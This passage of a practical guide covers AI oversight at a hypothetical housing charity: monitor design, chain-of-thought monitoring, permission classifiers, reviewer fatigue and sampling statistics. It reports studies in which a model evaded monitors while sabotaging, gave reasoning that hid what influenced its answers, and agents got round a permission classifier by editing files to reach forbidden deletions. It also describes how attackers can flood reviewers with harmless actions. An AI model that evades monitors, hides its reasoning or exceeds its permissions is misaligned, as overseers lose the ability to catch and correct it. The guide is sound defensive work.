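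Another option is to translate everything into English before the monitor checks it. A wrong date will usually survive translation, but a translator model may smooth over a confusing or rude sentence, so the monitor would assess a better email than the tenant received.

Some fixed rules also depend on language. The £150 payment cap works in any language, but a rule that searches for the word "eviction" won't find the Polish *eksmisja*. The charity must find these emails to meet its second guarantee, so its list needs the main terms in every language its tenants use. The charity should also hold any email in a language the list doesn't cover.

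### Small guard models on a device

Some users can't send text to a hosted monitor. A clinic may not be allowed to send patient records off-site, or an outreach worker may have no reliable internet connection. In either case, they can install a small guard model on a laptop or phone.

The hardware requirements are modest. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up about half a gigabyte if each parameter uses four bits. Cunningham and colleagues use a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token, so checking a 1,500-token email would take about 3 trillion operations. Assuming a laptop performs a trillion operations a second, each check would take three seconds, and checking all 700 of the charity's weekly tasks would take 35 minutes. A model with 4 billion parameters would take up about two gigabytes and check the same tasks in 2 hours 20 minutes.

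Accuracy is a bigger problem. The 1-billion-parameter models that McKenzie and colleagues tested did worse than the probes, whether trained for the task or only given instructions. A small model may still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, where it only has to pass on enough of the failures. If the organisation can't use a hosted judge, a person has to do the second-stage review, and the model's false alarms take up staff time.

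For the charity, a local model would save at most €1.40 a week, the cost of the hosted guard model. Someone would have to install it, update it and notice if it stopped running. The privacy benefit would also be small, because the agent already runs on a provider's servers. A local model makes more sense for an organisation whose AI system also runs on its own equipment.

### Whether to read the model's reasoning

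A monitor can read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning may reveal a mistaken assumption or a plan to get around a rule before the model does any harm. But including it gives the monitor more text to process, and recent results from OpenAI cast some doubt on how much it helps.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what Astra had done. Sol received only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI compared the results with those from monitoring Sol on the same tasks.

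- With only the reasoning, the monitor was less accurate for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning.
- With everything, it was also generally less accurate for Astra.
- With only actions and final answers, it was more accurate for Astra.

The decline occurred mainly because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter, is more often empty or nearly empty, and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, information about a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

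A tenant at the charity who writes "I think I have until the 30th" might similarly lead the agent to confirm the wrong date, and the agent's reasoning might not show why. A judge that compared the email with the landlord's notice could catch the error without knowing its cause.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In cases of moderate length, it followed users' instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes evaded monitors, and monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions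 without being told to.

Despite these findings, written reasoning is still useful to monitor. Across OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. But deployers shouldn't treat it as a guarantee, because the next version of a model may write less or write differently. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing more text. They fear that other companies will extend the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

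Users of hosted models may not be able to read the full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its open-weight gpt-oss models output their raw reasoning but its hosted models do not. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway OpenAI Reasoning*, users of the hosted models can receive summaries. A summary may leave out the sentence that would have revealed the problem.

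Suppose the charity did have the full text of the reasoning. If a task normally gives the judge 4,000 tokens to read and the reasoning adds 6,000, the price of a check might rise from €0.05 to €0.125 (all figures are invented). Checking every task would then cost €87.50 a week instead of €35, and the filter cascade would cost €10.15 instead of €4.90. The charity could afford the extra €5.25, but it would do better to spend it on sending the judge another 105 tasks a week at €0.05 each. Its main worries are wrong dates, payments and records, and the judge can check all of these against documents without reading the reasoning.

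An organisation whose agent writes software or administers computer systems might decide otherwise, because a single action may look harmless when the plan behind it is harmful, and there may be no document to compare the action with. If the organisation runs an open-weight model that outputs its raw reasoning, it could include that reasoning in the checks on its riskiest tasks, as long as the monitor also reads the actions.

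## How to use scarce human attention and expertise

The charity's staff have four hours a week for all their reviews, including whatever the monitors flag. For every four minutes they spend approving routine actions, one suspicious case goes unread.

### Four uses of people

People can approve each action before it happens, approve a plan before the agent starts work, handle alerts from monitors, or be accountable for the system as a whole.

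| Use of people | Knowledge | Time | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether this action is right for this case | Minutes per action, while the agent waits | The action's effect and the documents behind it | To refuse or change the action |
| Approving a plan | How the whole job should go, and what could go wrong | One longer session before the job starts | The steps, the people affected and the limits that will apply | To change or reject the plan |
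| Handling alerts | What the agent's failures look like and how to correct them | Regular sessions, frequent enough to act before the time to harm runs out | The flagged case, the reason for the flag and the log | To halt the agent and correct the damage |
| Answering for the system | What the agent is for, how well its oversight works and which risks the charity has accepted | An hour or two a month, and more after an incident | Failure rates, incidents, complaints and costs | To restrict the agent, pay for changes or withdraw it |

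Approving each action takes the most time. Tom Adeyemi can read the 20 or so emails a week that give an eviction date, but the agent takes about 8,400 actions a week. Approving them all would take more than 23 hours, even at ten seconds each.

Approving a plan works well for a large job made up of similar steps. Suppose the law changes and the agent has to write to 60 tenants. Reading every email would take the full four hours. In 15 minutes, a caseworker could check the list of recipients, the template and the rule for filling in each date. This would catch a mistake in the template, which would affect all 60 tenants, but not a wrong date in one tenant's email.

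Alan Marsh is accountable for the system as part of his job as director, outside the four hours. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent overseers, but the charity needs someone in this role whether or not the Act applies, because a caseworker who rejects the same kind of bad email every week can't decide to stop using the agent for that work.

It helps to decide in advance which actions need approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise AI agents in *Let the Agent Do It?* How closely the practitioners checked an agent's work depended partly on the risk of the action and the importance of the task, but also on time pressure. A wrong eviction date is just as harmful when the charity is busy, so whether someone checks it shouldn't depend on how much time staff have that day.

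### What happens when people approve every action

Much of the evidence on approving individual actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. It originally asked for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an alternative that replaces most of these requests with automated checks.

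Auto mode always allows actions that only read information. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that checks them in up to two steps. The first is a fast yes-or-no check, in which the model is told to err on the side of blocking. If this check flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

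Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, compares this classifier with human approval. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands. (Subtraction from the published totals gives the 137 and the 110 in the table.)

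| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Asking people to approve whatever the classifier had allowed would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they blocked just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

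The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like reviewer fatigue, in which people pay less attention with each case they review. But even early in a session they approved about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue can't fully explain their errors. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for reasons to doubt it.

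Real users also approve almost every permission request. Anthropic reports that they accept 97% of requests in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The contrast with plans is better evidence, because users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some may prefer another approach, but they must at least be reading the plans.

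Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product, which it had a commercial interest in promoting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something and may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database. The tasks also all involved code. A caseworker who knows the tenant might notice a wrong eviction date more readily than a tester notices a dangerous command, or might trust the agent more after months of correct answers. The charity therefore can't use 13.6% as the catch rate for its own staff. The blogger Simon Willison, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of its defences against hidden instructions.

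Some evidence from outside Anthropic points the same way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

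Approval requests can also leave out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. The charity would create the same problem if it asked Tom Adeyemi to approve an eviction date without showing him the landlord's notice.

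Deciding in advance doesn't always solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some chose whether to approve each action, some left the review to a model, and some wrote policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. A person may agree to a policy without foreseeing what it will permit, so the charity should test each policy on past cases before relying on it.

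### Why miss rates range from 11% to 81%

Three published tests of the same classifier give very different results.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands placed in test sessions | 11% |

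The highest figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers gave the agent 128 requests to delete old files or code branches, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). A language model classified the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44.

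The tests differ greatly in difficulty. Recognising a clearly dangerous command doesn't require knowing the user's intentions. Ji and colleagues set a harder test, using requests such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" and placing permitted and forbidden jobs side by side under similar names. This tests a known weakness, since in most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

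It also matters which actions the classifier examines. In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. For example, if the command for deleting stored files was unavailable, the agent would edit the file that listed them instead. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, and it also blocked 32% of the safe ones.

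The March figure is based on 52 cases that Anthropic found because employees had refused the actions at the time or someone had flagged them later. The sample therefore can't include any cases that nobody noticed, and it is small enough that the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

Finally, the product changed between the tests. Before the August announcement, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the classifier's miss rate on those and similar attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody seems to have repeated the April test on the newer version, so its result may be out of date.

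Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the two results come from different workloads. A deployer that sees a catch rate in a sales brochure should ask which cases it covers, how they were chosen and whether it counts actions that never reach the monitor. A monitor on the charity's outgoing email could catch every wrong date in those emails and still miss one the agent wrote in a case record, which a caseworker then read out over the phone.

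### How many alerts four hours can cover

The charity had planned for 10 failures a week and about 11 flags from its cascade. Suppose that in live use the agent fails in only 0.5% of its 700 weekly tasks, or 3.5 a week (all the figures here are invented). The cascade catches 77% of those failures, as planned, but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable tasks, because the judge often lacks the document it needs and flags the task as a precaution.

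*Real failures flagged: 3.5 × 0.77 = 2.7*

*Acceptable tasks flagged: 696.5 × 0.05 = 34.8*

Staff receive about 37 alerts a week, fewer than three of them real. Reading the alerts takes two and a half hours, which cuts the number of cases they can review from 60 to about 22. The eviction emails account for 20 of those, leaving almost no time for Ruth Pryce's weekly review of case records, which the charity's third guarantee depends on.

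Only 7% of the alerts are real. The share would be 18% if 10 tasks a week went wrong, but fewer do. A caseworker who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next alert without reading it properly.

The charity can adjust the score at which the monitor flags a task.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a week | Of which real | Reviews left out of 60 | Left after eviction emails |
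|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 10% | 73 | 3.2 | None | None |
| Current | 77% | 5% | 37 | 2.7 | 22 | 2 |
| Higher | 60% | 1% | 9 | 2.1 | 51 | 31 |

If the threshold were lowered, the monitor would flag more failures but staff would find fewer of them. After the eviction emails, staff have time for 40 reviews. If they read 40 of the 73 alerts in no particular order, they would find about 1.7 real failures a week, fewer than at either of the other thresholds.

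Raising the threshold would spare staff more than 28 reviews a week, but the monitor would miss about 73 failures a year instead of 42. At the current threshold, staff read about 48 extra alerts, more than three hours' work, for each additional failure they find. That is probably a poor use of their time if most of those failures are clumsy replies. The charity could keep the current threshold for tasks that involve payments and raise it for general enquiries.

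A second check can reduce the number of alerts people must review. In Anthropic's March figures, the fast check alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a reasoning step as the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If those rates held for the charity's tasks, which is far from certain, the fast check alone would produce about 62 alerts a week, and the two checks together would produce about 6, half of them real.

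These calculations assume that people read the last alert as carefully as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then becomes less reliable with each additional one. With a capacity of 25 cases, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it sent every action. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and the result follows from its assumption about fatigue, so the charity can't use it to estimate how many alerts a caseworker can handle. But the assumption fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

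In the same simulation, an attacker could hide a harmful action among so many harmless ones that the reviewer stopped paying attention. When the guard referred most routine actions to a person, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. A faulty agent could have the same effect by accident.

The charity can reduce fatigue at no cost by spreading its alert reviews over the week. Reviewing seven or eight alerts each morning takes half an hour, while reviewing all 37 on a Friday would take most of the afternoon.

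### When human oversight is fictional

If the trustees want to say that a person approves everything the agent does, staff will have to review the other 680 tasks in the 160 minutes a week left after the eviction emails, or 14 seconds each. The log would show a human approval for every task, but nobody could read the messages and check them against the case file in that time.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person is formally in charge of checking an AI system but lacks the practical capacity to judge it independently. They argue that an organisation may then treat a recorded review as evidence of control, even though the review could not have detected or stopped a harmful action. Their article is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

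Fictional oversight can be worse than an admitted gap. If the charity knows that nobody checks its general enquiries, it can restrict what the agent says in them. If it wrongly believes that someone checks them, it may give the agent more freedom and, when something goes wrong, blame the caseworker who clicked "approve".

Kasneci and Kasneci list several things that a reviewer needs. At the charity, they would look like this:

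- **Time.** The rota reserves four minutes for each case, and nobody expects Tom Adeyemi to fit the reviews in between appointments.
- **Expertise.** The reviewer could work out the eviction date without the agent.
- **Evidence.** The screen shows the landlord's notice as well as the agent's email.
- **Authority.** The reviewer can correct the email or halt the agent without asking a manager.
- **Protection.** Nobody criticises the reviewer for a delay caused by a reasonable doubt.

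The check can fail if any one of these is missing. Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. A hurried reviewer might, for example, change a correct date to a wrong one.

Even with all five in place, a reviewer may still defer to the agent. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations from the system didn't reliably help. They recommend making reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. The charity could go further by having Tom Adeyemi enter the date from the notice before he sees the agent's answer, so that he can't simply agree with it. The software would then compare the two dates. This takes little longer than reading the email.

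The charity also needs to know whether its reviews work. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring the average review time, how often reviewers override or escalate a decision, and how many planted errors they catch. Review times can reveal an impossible workload, since nobody can check an eviction date in 14 seconds. The override rate is harder to interpret. If Adeyemi approves 97% of emails, either the agent is usually right or he has stopped checking. The charity can test which is true by seeing whether he catches planted errors.

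### Borrowing expertise

The charity can borrow the technical expertise its staff lack from its provider, other organisations in its sector or an outside reviewer.

Provider tools need the least work. Claude Code's classifier comes with more than 20 types of action to block and a tested set of instructions, which a small software team would struggle to write on its own. Users can add their own rules. The charity's provider might offer something similar for payments and email, but that won't cover the deadlines in housing law.

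A deployer that relies on these tools also depends on the provider's decisions about them. In March 2026, auto mode was opt-in. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

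The new default may well be safer for most users, but an organisation whose written procedures require a person to approve each action could find that nobody is doing so. Anthropic says it doesn't change a default for users who have set it explicitly. The charity should therefore explicitly set every setting that a guarantee depends on, and check those settings after each update. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

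A shared service could supply skills that no small organisation can afford alone. Ten housing charities could jointly employ one engineer, who would spend about half a day a week on each. They could also share a list of eviction deadlines, a collection of past errors and tested instructions for a judge model. At a February 2026 panel on AI assurance, the independent checking of whether AI systems are trustworthy, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft called for shared infrastructure of this kind. Digital Watch's summary of the panel, *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), also reports a warning from the AI researcher Vukosi Marivate that such frameworks may not suit the places that use them unless people there understand them.

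A mistake in the shared list could affect all ten charities. If the list gave an English deadline for a Scottish eviction, every member's monitor would approve the same wrong date. Each charity should have a caseworker check the parts that apply to its own tenants. The members also need to agree whose problem the engineer deals with first when several agents fail on the same morning. They should remove tenants' personal details before sharing any past cases.

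An outside reviewer can offer independence that a provider assessing its own product can't. The charity might pay a machine-learning consultant for two days a year to test its monitors and set their thresholds, and a housing solicitor to read some of the agent's advice, since neither could do the other's job. The charity would have trouble judging a consultant's competence because the profession is still developing. At the same panel, Stephanie Ifayemi of Partnership on AI named routes to professional accreditation as something to create over the following year.

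Outside reviewers see only what the charity shows them, and they won't be there when an alert arrives. They may take their knowledge with them when they leave. The contract should require the consultant to hand over the test cases, the results and a plain explanation of each threshold, so that somebody else can repeat the work. Alan Marsh should be able to explain from those notes why the monitor flags 9 tasks a week instead of 37, and what the charity gave up in return.

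## How much to sample, and how to test that the oversight still works

The charity gets about nine alerts a week with its monitor at the higher threshold. If a software update broke the monitor so that it passed everything, the alerts would stop, and staff might think the agent had caused no problems that week.

To find out what the monitor misses, staff have to review some of the tasks it passed. They should pick these at random, because a caseworker who picks tasks that look suspicious will mostly find the failures she already expects. Alerts and eviction emails use 29 of the 60 weekly reviews, which leaves 31 for the random sample.

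### How many cases to review

Suppose a share *p* of tasks go wrong. A randomly chosen task is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* tasks in a sample are acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the sample must be large enough to bring this down to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

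The table rounds the results up.

| Share of tasks that go wrong | Reviews needed | Weeks at 60 a week | Weeks at 31 a week | Weeks at 22 a week | Reviews needed if the reviewer recognises 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 49 |
| 1% | 299 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 | 97 | 137 | 4,992 |

If 1% of tasks go wrong, staff need to review 299 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That would take five weeks if they spent all of their four hours a week on it. At the monitor's old threshold, alerts left time for only 22 reviews a week, so the sample would have taken about fourteen weeks, and nobody would have read the eviction emails. At the new threshold, it takes ten weeks.

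The last column allows for reviewers who miss some failures. If they recognise a share *s* of the failures they see, *s* × *p* replaces *p* in the formula. Epidemiologists make a similar adjustment when they test herds for disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives methods that account for tests that miss infected animals.

If staff review a sample of *n* cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, works when *n* is more than about 30. (The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996; for 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.) After 310 clean reviews, the charity could conclude that fewer than about 1% of the tasks it sampled from go wrong, which could still mean almost seven failures a week.

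Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups, but the upper limit it gives is much higher. About 31 of the charity's 310 reviews would cover tasks in languages other than English. If all 31 were clean, the failure rate for tenants who use those languages could still be almost 10%.

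*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial found none. If the charity's reviewers recognise only 60% of failures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

### Which guarantees a sample can support

Sampling suits the charity's third guarantee, that staff have at least a 95% chance of noticing if 10% or more of a week's record changes are wrong. This takes 29 reviews a week. If each task includes one record change, the weekly sample of 31 is just large enough. But if Ruth Pryce recognises only 60% of wrong entries, she needs 49 reviews. The charity would then have to find more hours for reviewing, or raise the guarantee's threshold from 10% to about 16%.

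Finding one wrong record doesn't mean that 10% are wrong. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if every test for an animal disease is negative, officials can conclude that the disease is rarer than their chosen threshold, but one positive test doesn't show that it is more common. Even if only 1% of record changes were wrong, a sample of 31 would contain at least one error in about a quarter of weeks. Pryce should treat a single error as a reason to look up similar changes in the log, and call it a pattern only if she finds more errors there.

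Sampling can't support the second guarantee, that staff find 90% of wrong eviction dates. A random sample of 31 of the 700 tasks would include only about 4% of the wrong dates, so Tom Adeyemi has to read every eviction email. Sampling can't support the payment guarantee either, because a review happens after the money has gone.

Sampling also doesn't help much with rare harms. A failure that affects one task in 10,000 would happen three or four times a year at the charity. Staff would have to review almost 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take more than 18 years. If such a failure could do serious harm, the charity needs an access limit or a check on every case.

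The formula also assumes that failures are independent of each other, but an agent's mistakes often come in batches. Stevenson describes a correction called the design effect:

*D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ*

Here *b* is the number of cases from each batch, and *ρ* measures how alike cases in the same batch are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If Pryce took all 31 reviews from Monday's tasks and *ρ* were 0.1, *D* would be 4, and she would learn about as much as from 8 independent reviews. She should draw the sample from the whole week instead.

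### Sampling more where the stakes are higher

The charity reads every eviction email and every flagged task but less than 5% of the rest. This is stratified sampling, which divides cases into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. The table shows invented figures for a ten-week period.

| Group | Tasks | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
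| Eviction emails | 200 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Other tasks the monitor flagged | 90 | 90 | 21 | 21 |
| Everything else | 6,710 | 310 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 7,000 | 600 | 24 | 45 |

Staff found 24 failures in 600 reviews, or 4%, but the agent doesn't fail in 4% of its tasks. The reviews included every task in the groups where failures were most likely. To estimate the overall rate, the charity has to multiply each group's failure rate by that group's share of all tasks, then add the results:

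*(200/7,000 × 2/200) + (90/7,000 × 21/90) + (6,710/7,000 × 1/310) = 0.64%*

The same figures suggest that the monitor caught roughly 49% of failures outside the eviction emails (21 of an estimated 43). But that estimate depends on a single failure found in a random sample of 310, which is consistent with anything from about 1 to 120 missed failures. The true catch rate could be as low as 15% or as high as 97%.

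Moving reviews to one group of tasks lowers the chance of catching errors in the others. Suppose the charity used ten of its 31 weekly reviews for tasks that involve payments. If 10% of the week's record changes were wrong, and all the wrong ones were in other tasks, the chance of noticing would fall from 96% to 91%, and the third guarantee would fail. Since the payment system already enforces the caps, the charity is better off keeping all 31 reviews random.

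### Getting more from a small number of reviews

A deployer can also vary the sampling rate case by case. If a monitor's score suggests that a task is likely to be wrong, staff can make it five times as likely to enter the sample and then count it as a fifth of a case. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined importance sampling with strata. They tested the combination on six datasets with known answers, so they could compare each estimate with the true error rate. In Amazon's own dataset of 342,035 cases, the model was wrong 0.44% of the time. With 500 reviewed cases, the estimate was 2.57 times as efficient as random sampling when they used strata alone, and 6.32 times as efficient when they used the combination. A random sample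 would have needed about 3,160 reviews to match the combination.

The gains were smaller elsewhere and sometimes disappeared. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 reviews, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though the combination did better. On a handwritten-digit dataset with 80 reviews, adding strata made importance sampling less efficient. All six tests used classifiers that score their own answers. The charity's agent doesn't, so staff would have to use the guard model's score, and nobody knows how well that score predicts the agent's mistakes.

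Other researchers try to review only when something seems to have changed. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tests this on software that identifies devices from their network traffic. The method measures concept drift, a change over time in how a model's inputs relate to the right answers. It uses that measurement to set how many cases to label in each period, then retrains the software on them. It labelled 0.083% of the traffic instead of 0.1%, about a sixth less, and the software's accuracy score fell only from 0.897 to 0.893. The charity could review more tasks after a change in housing law, but it can't do many fewer reviews in quiet weeks, because its third guarantee needs 29 every week.

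Some methods use no reviews much of the time. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) describe a method that estimates how far a model's performance has shifted as its data gradually change, and requests labels from people only when the estimate becomes too uncertain. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a label-free alarm meant to ignore harmless changes, but its detection rate varied between runs and it needed careful tuning. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out that this kind of alarm doesn't directly estimate the error rate. A charity with no engineer would struggle to run either method.

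### The mistake of checking a running total

Suppose Pryce adds each week's results to a running total and tests whether the failure rate is above 1%, using an ordinary statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The 5% figure applies to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. If she plans to act the first time a test shows a rate above 1%, each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall risk keeps growing.

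*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tests repeated checking on 1,000 simulated surveys in which nothing influenced people's choices. When the researchers checked continuously up to 2,500 respondents, the ordinary test found a false effect in about 35% of the surveys. A method designed for repeated checks kept that rate below 5%. Weekly checks would produce fewer false findings than continuous ones, but the charity plans to keep checking for years.

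Pryce can avoid the problem with a sequential method, which keeps a score instead of a running percentage. She chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1%, and a rate that would worry her, say 5%. The score starts at 1. She multiplies it by 5 (5% divided by 1%) for each failure and by 0.96 (95% divided by 99%) for each acceptable task. She raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow:

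*0.01 × (0.05 / 0.01) + 0.99 × (0.95 / 0.99) = 1*

Ville's inequality then means the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often Pryce looks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends the inequality as a basis for continuous monitoring. Here is an invented month in which the agent gets worse.

| Week | Tasks reviewed | Failures | Score at the end of the week |
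|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 31 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 31 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 31 | 2 | 23 |

If the rate were 5% from the start, the alarm would come after two or three weeks on average. But after a long run of good weeks the score is close to zero, and it would take much longer to reach 20 if a problem then began. Pryce should therefore reset the score to 1 each quarter. Each quarter then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, which averages out to at most about one every five years.

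*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related method for monthly checks on models that predict whether borrowers will repay. If its statistical assumptions hold, the method guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. *CURA* (2026) tests a similar alarm within a single task, on agents that operate a computer step by step. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the alarm wrongly flagged 9.7% of successful runs. It caught fewer failures than the paper's main method but caught them earlier.

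Keeping several scores raises the risk of a false alarm again. If the charity had one for each of five languages, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 25%. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 100 would bring that chance back to 5%, but each alarm would then need more evidence. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) estimates that, with between 1 and 1,000 groups, complete freedom to look at any group at any time makes the margins of error 3.9 to 5.8 times as wide as for a single planned look.

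### Planting known failures

Random samples contain too few failures to measure a catch rate well, so the charity has to plant known failures in the workflow and check whether the oversight catches them. These are called seeded test cases.

To test Tom Adeyemi's reviews, Ruth Pryce copies a past eviction email, changes the date and files it under an invented tenant whose email address belongs to the charity. Adeyemi knows test cases exist but not which ones. The log marks each one as a test so it doesn't count as a real failure and nobody contacts a real tenant about it.

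The sample-size formula works here too, with misses in place of failures. If Adeyemi catches 29 seeded cases in a row, the charity can be 95% confident that he catches at least 90%. If he misses one, he needs to catch 45 out of 46 for the same confidence. The test is demanding because a reviewer who catches 95% of wrong dates would catch all 29 less than a quarter of the time. One miss is therefore a reason to continue testing, and doesn't show that he has broken the guarantee.

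At two a week, the 29 seeded cases take 15 weeks. Reviewing them uses eight minutes a week, which cuts the random sample from 31 cases to 29, the smallest that the third guarantee allows.

Testing the automated monitor takes almost no staff time once the cases exist. At €0.05 a check, running the judge on 100 seeded failures costs €5. If the monitor caught 60 of them, its catch rate on cases of this type would probably lie between 50% and 70%, compared with 15% to 97% from the random sample.

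However, that figure applies only to failures like the planted ones. As with Claude Code's classifier, the result depends heavily on how hard the cases are. The charity should therefore plant errors of graded difficulty, such as a date that is a month out, a date that is one day out, and a deadline that would be right for a different type of notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used graded difficulty to test tools that detect changes to language models. They made 290 altered versions of five models, some with only one step of extra training, to find the smallest change that each tool reliably detected.

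Seeded cases can't reveal an error if the person who plants them makes it too, for example because the charity's own list of deadlines is wrong. IHI recommends tracking patient outcomes as well as a model's accuracy, but warns that this takes a lot of work. The charity could phone ten tenants each quarter to ask whether the court accepted their papers on time.

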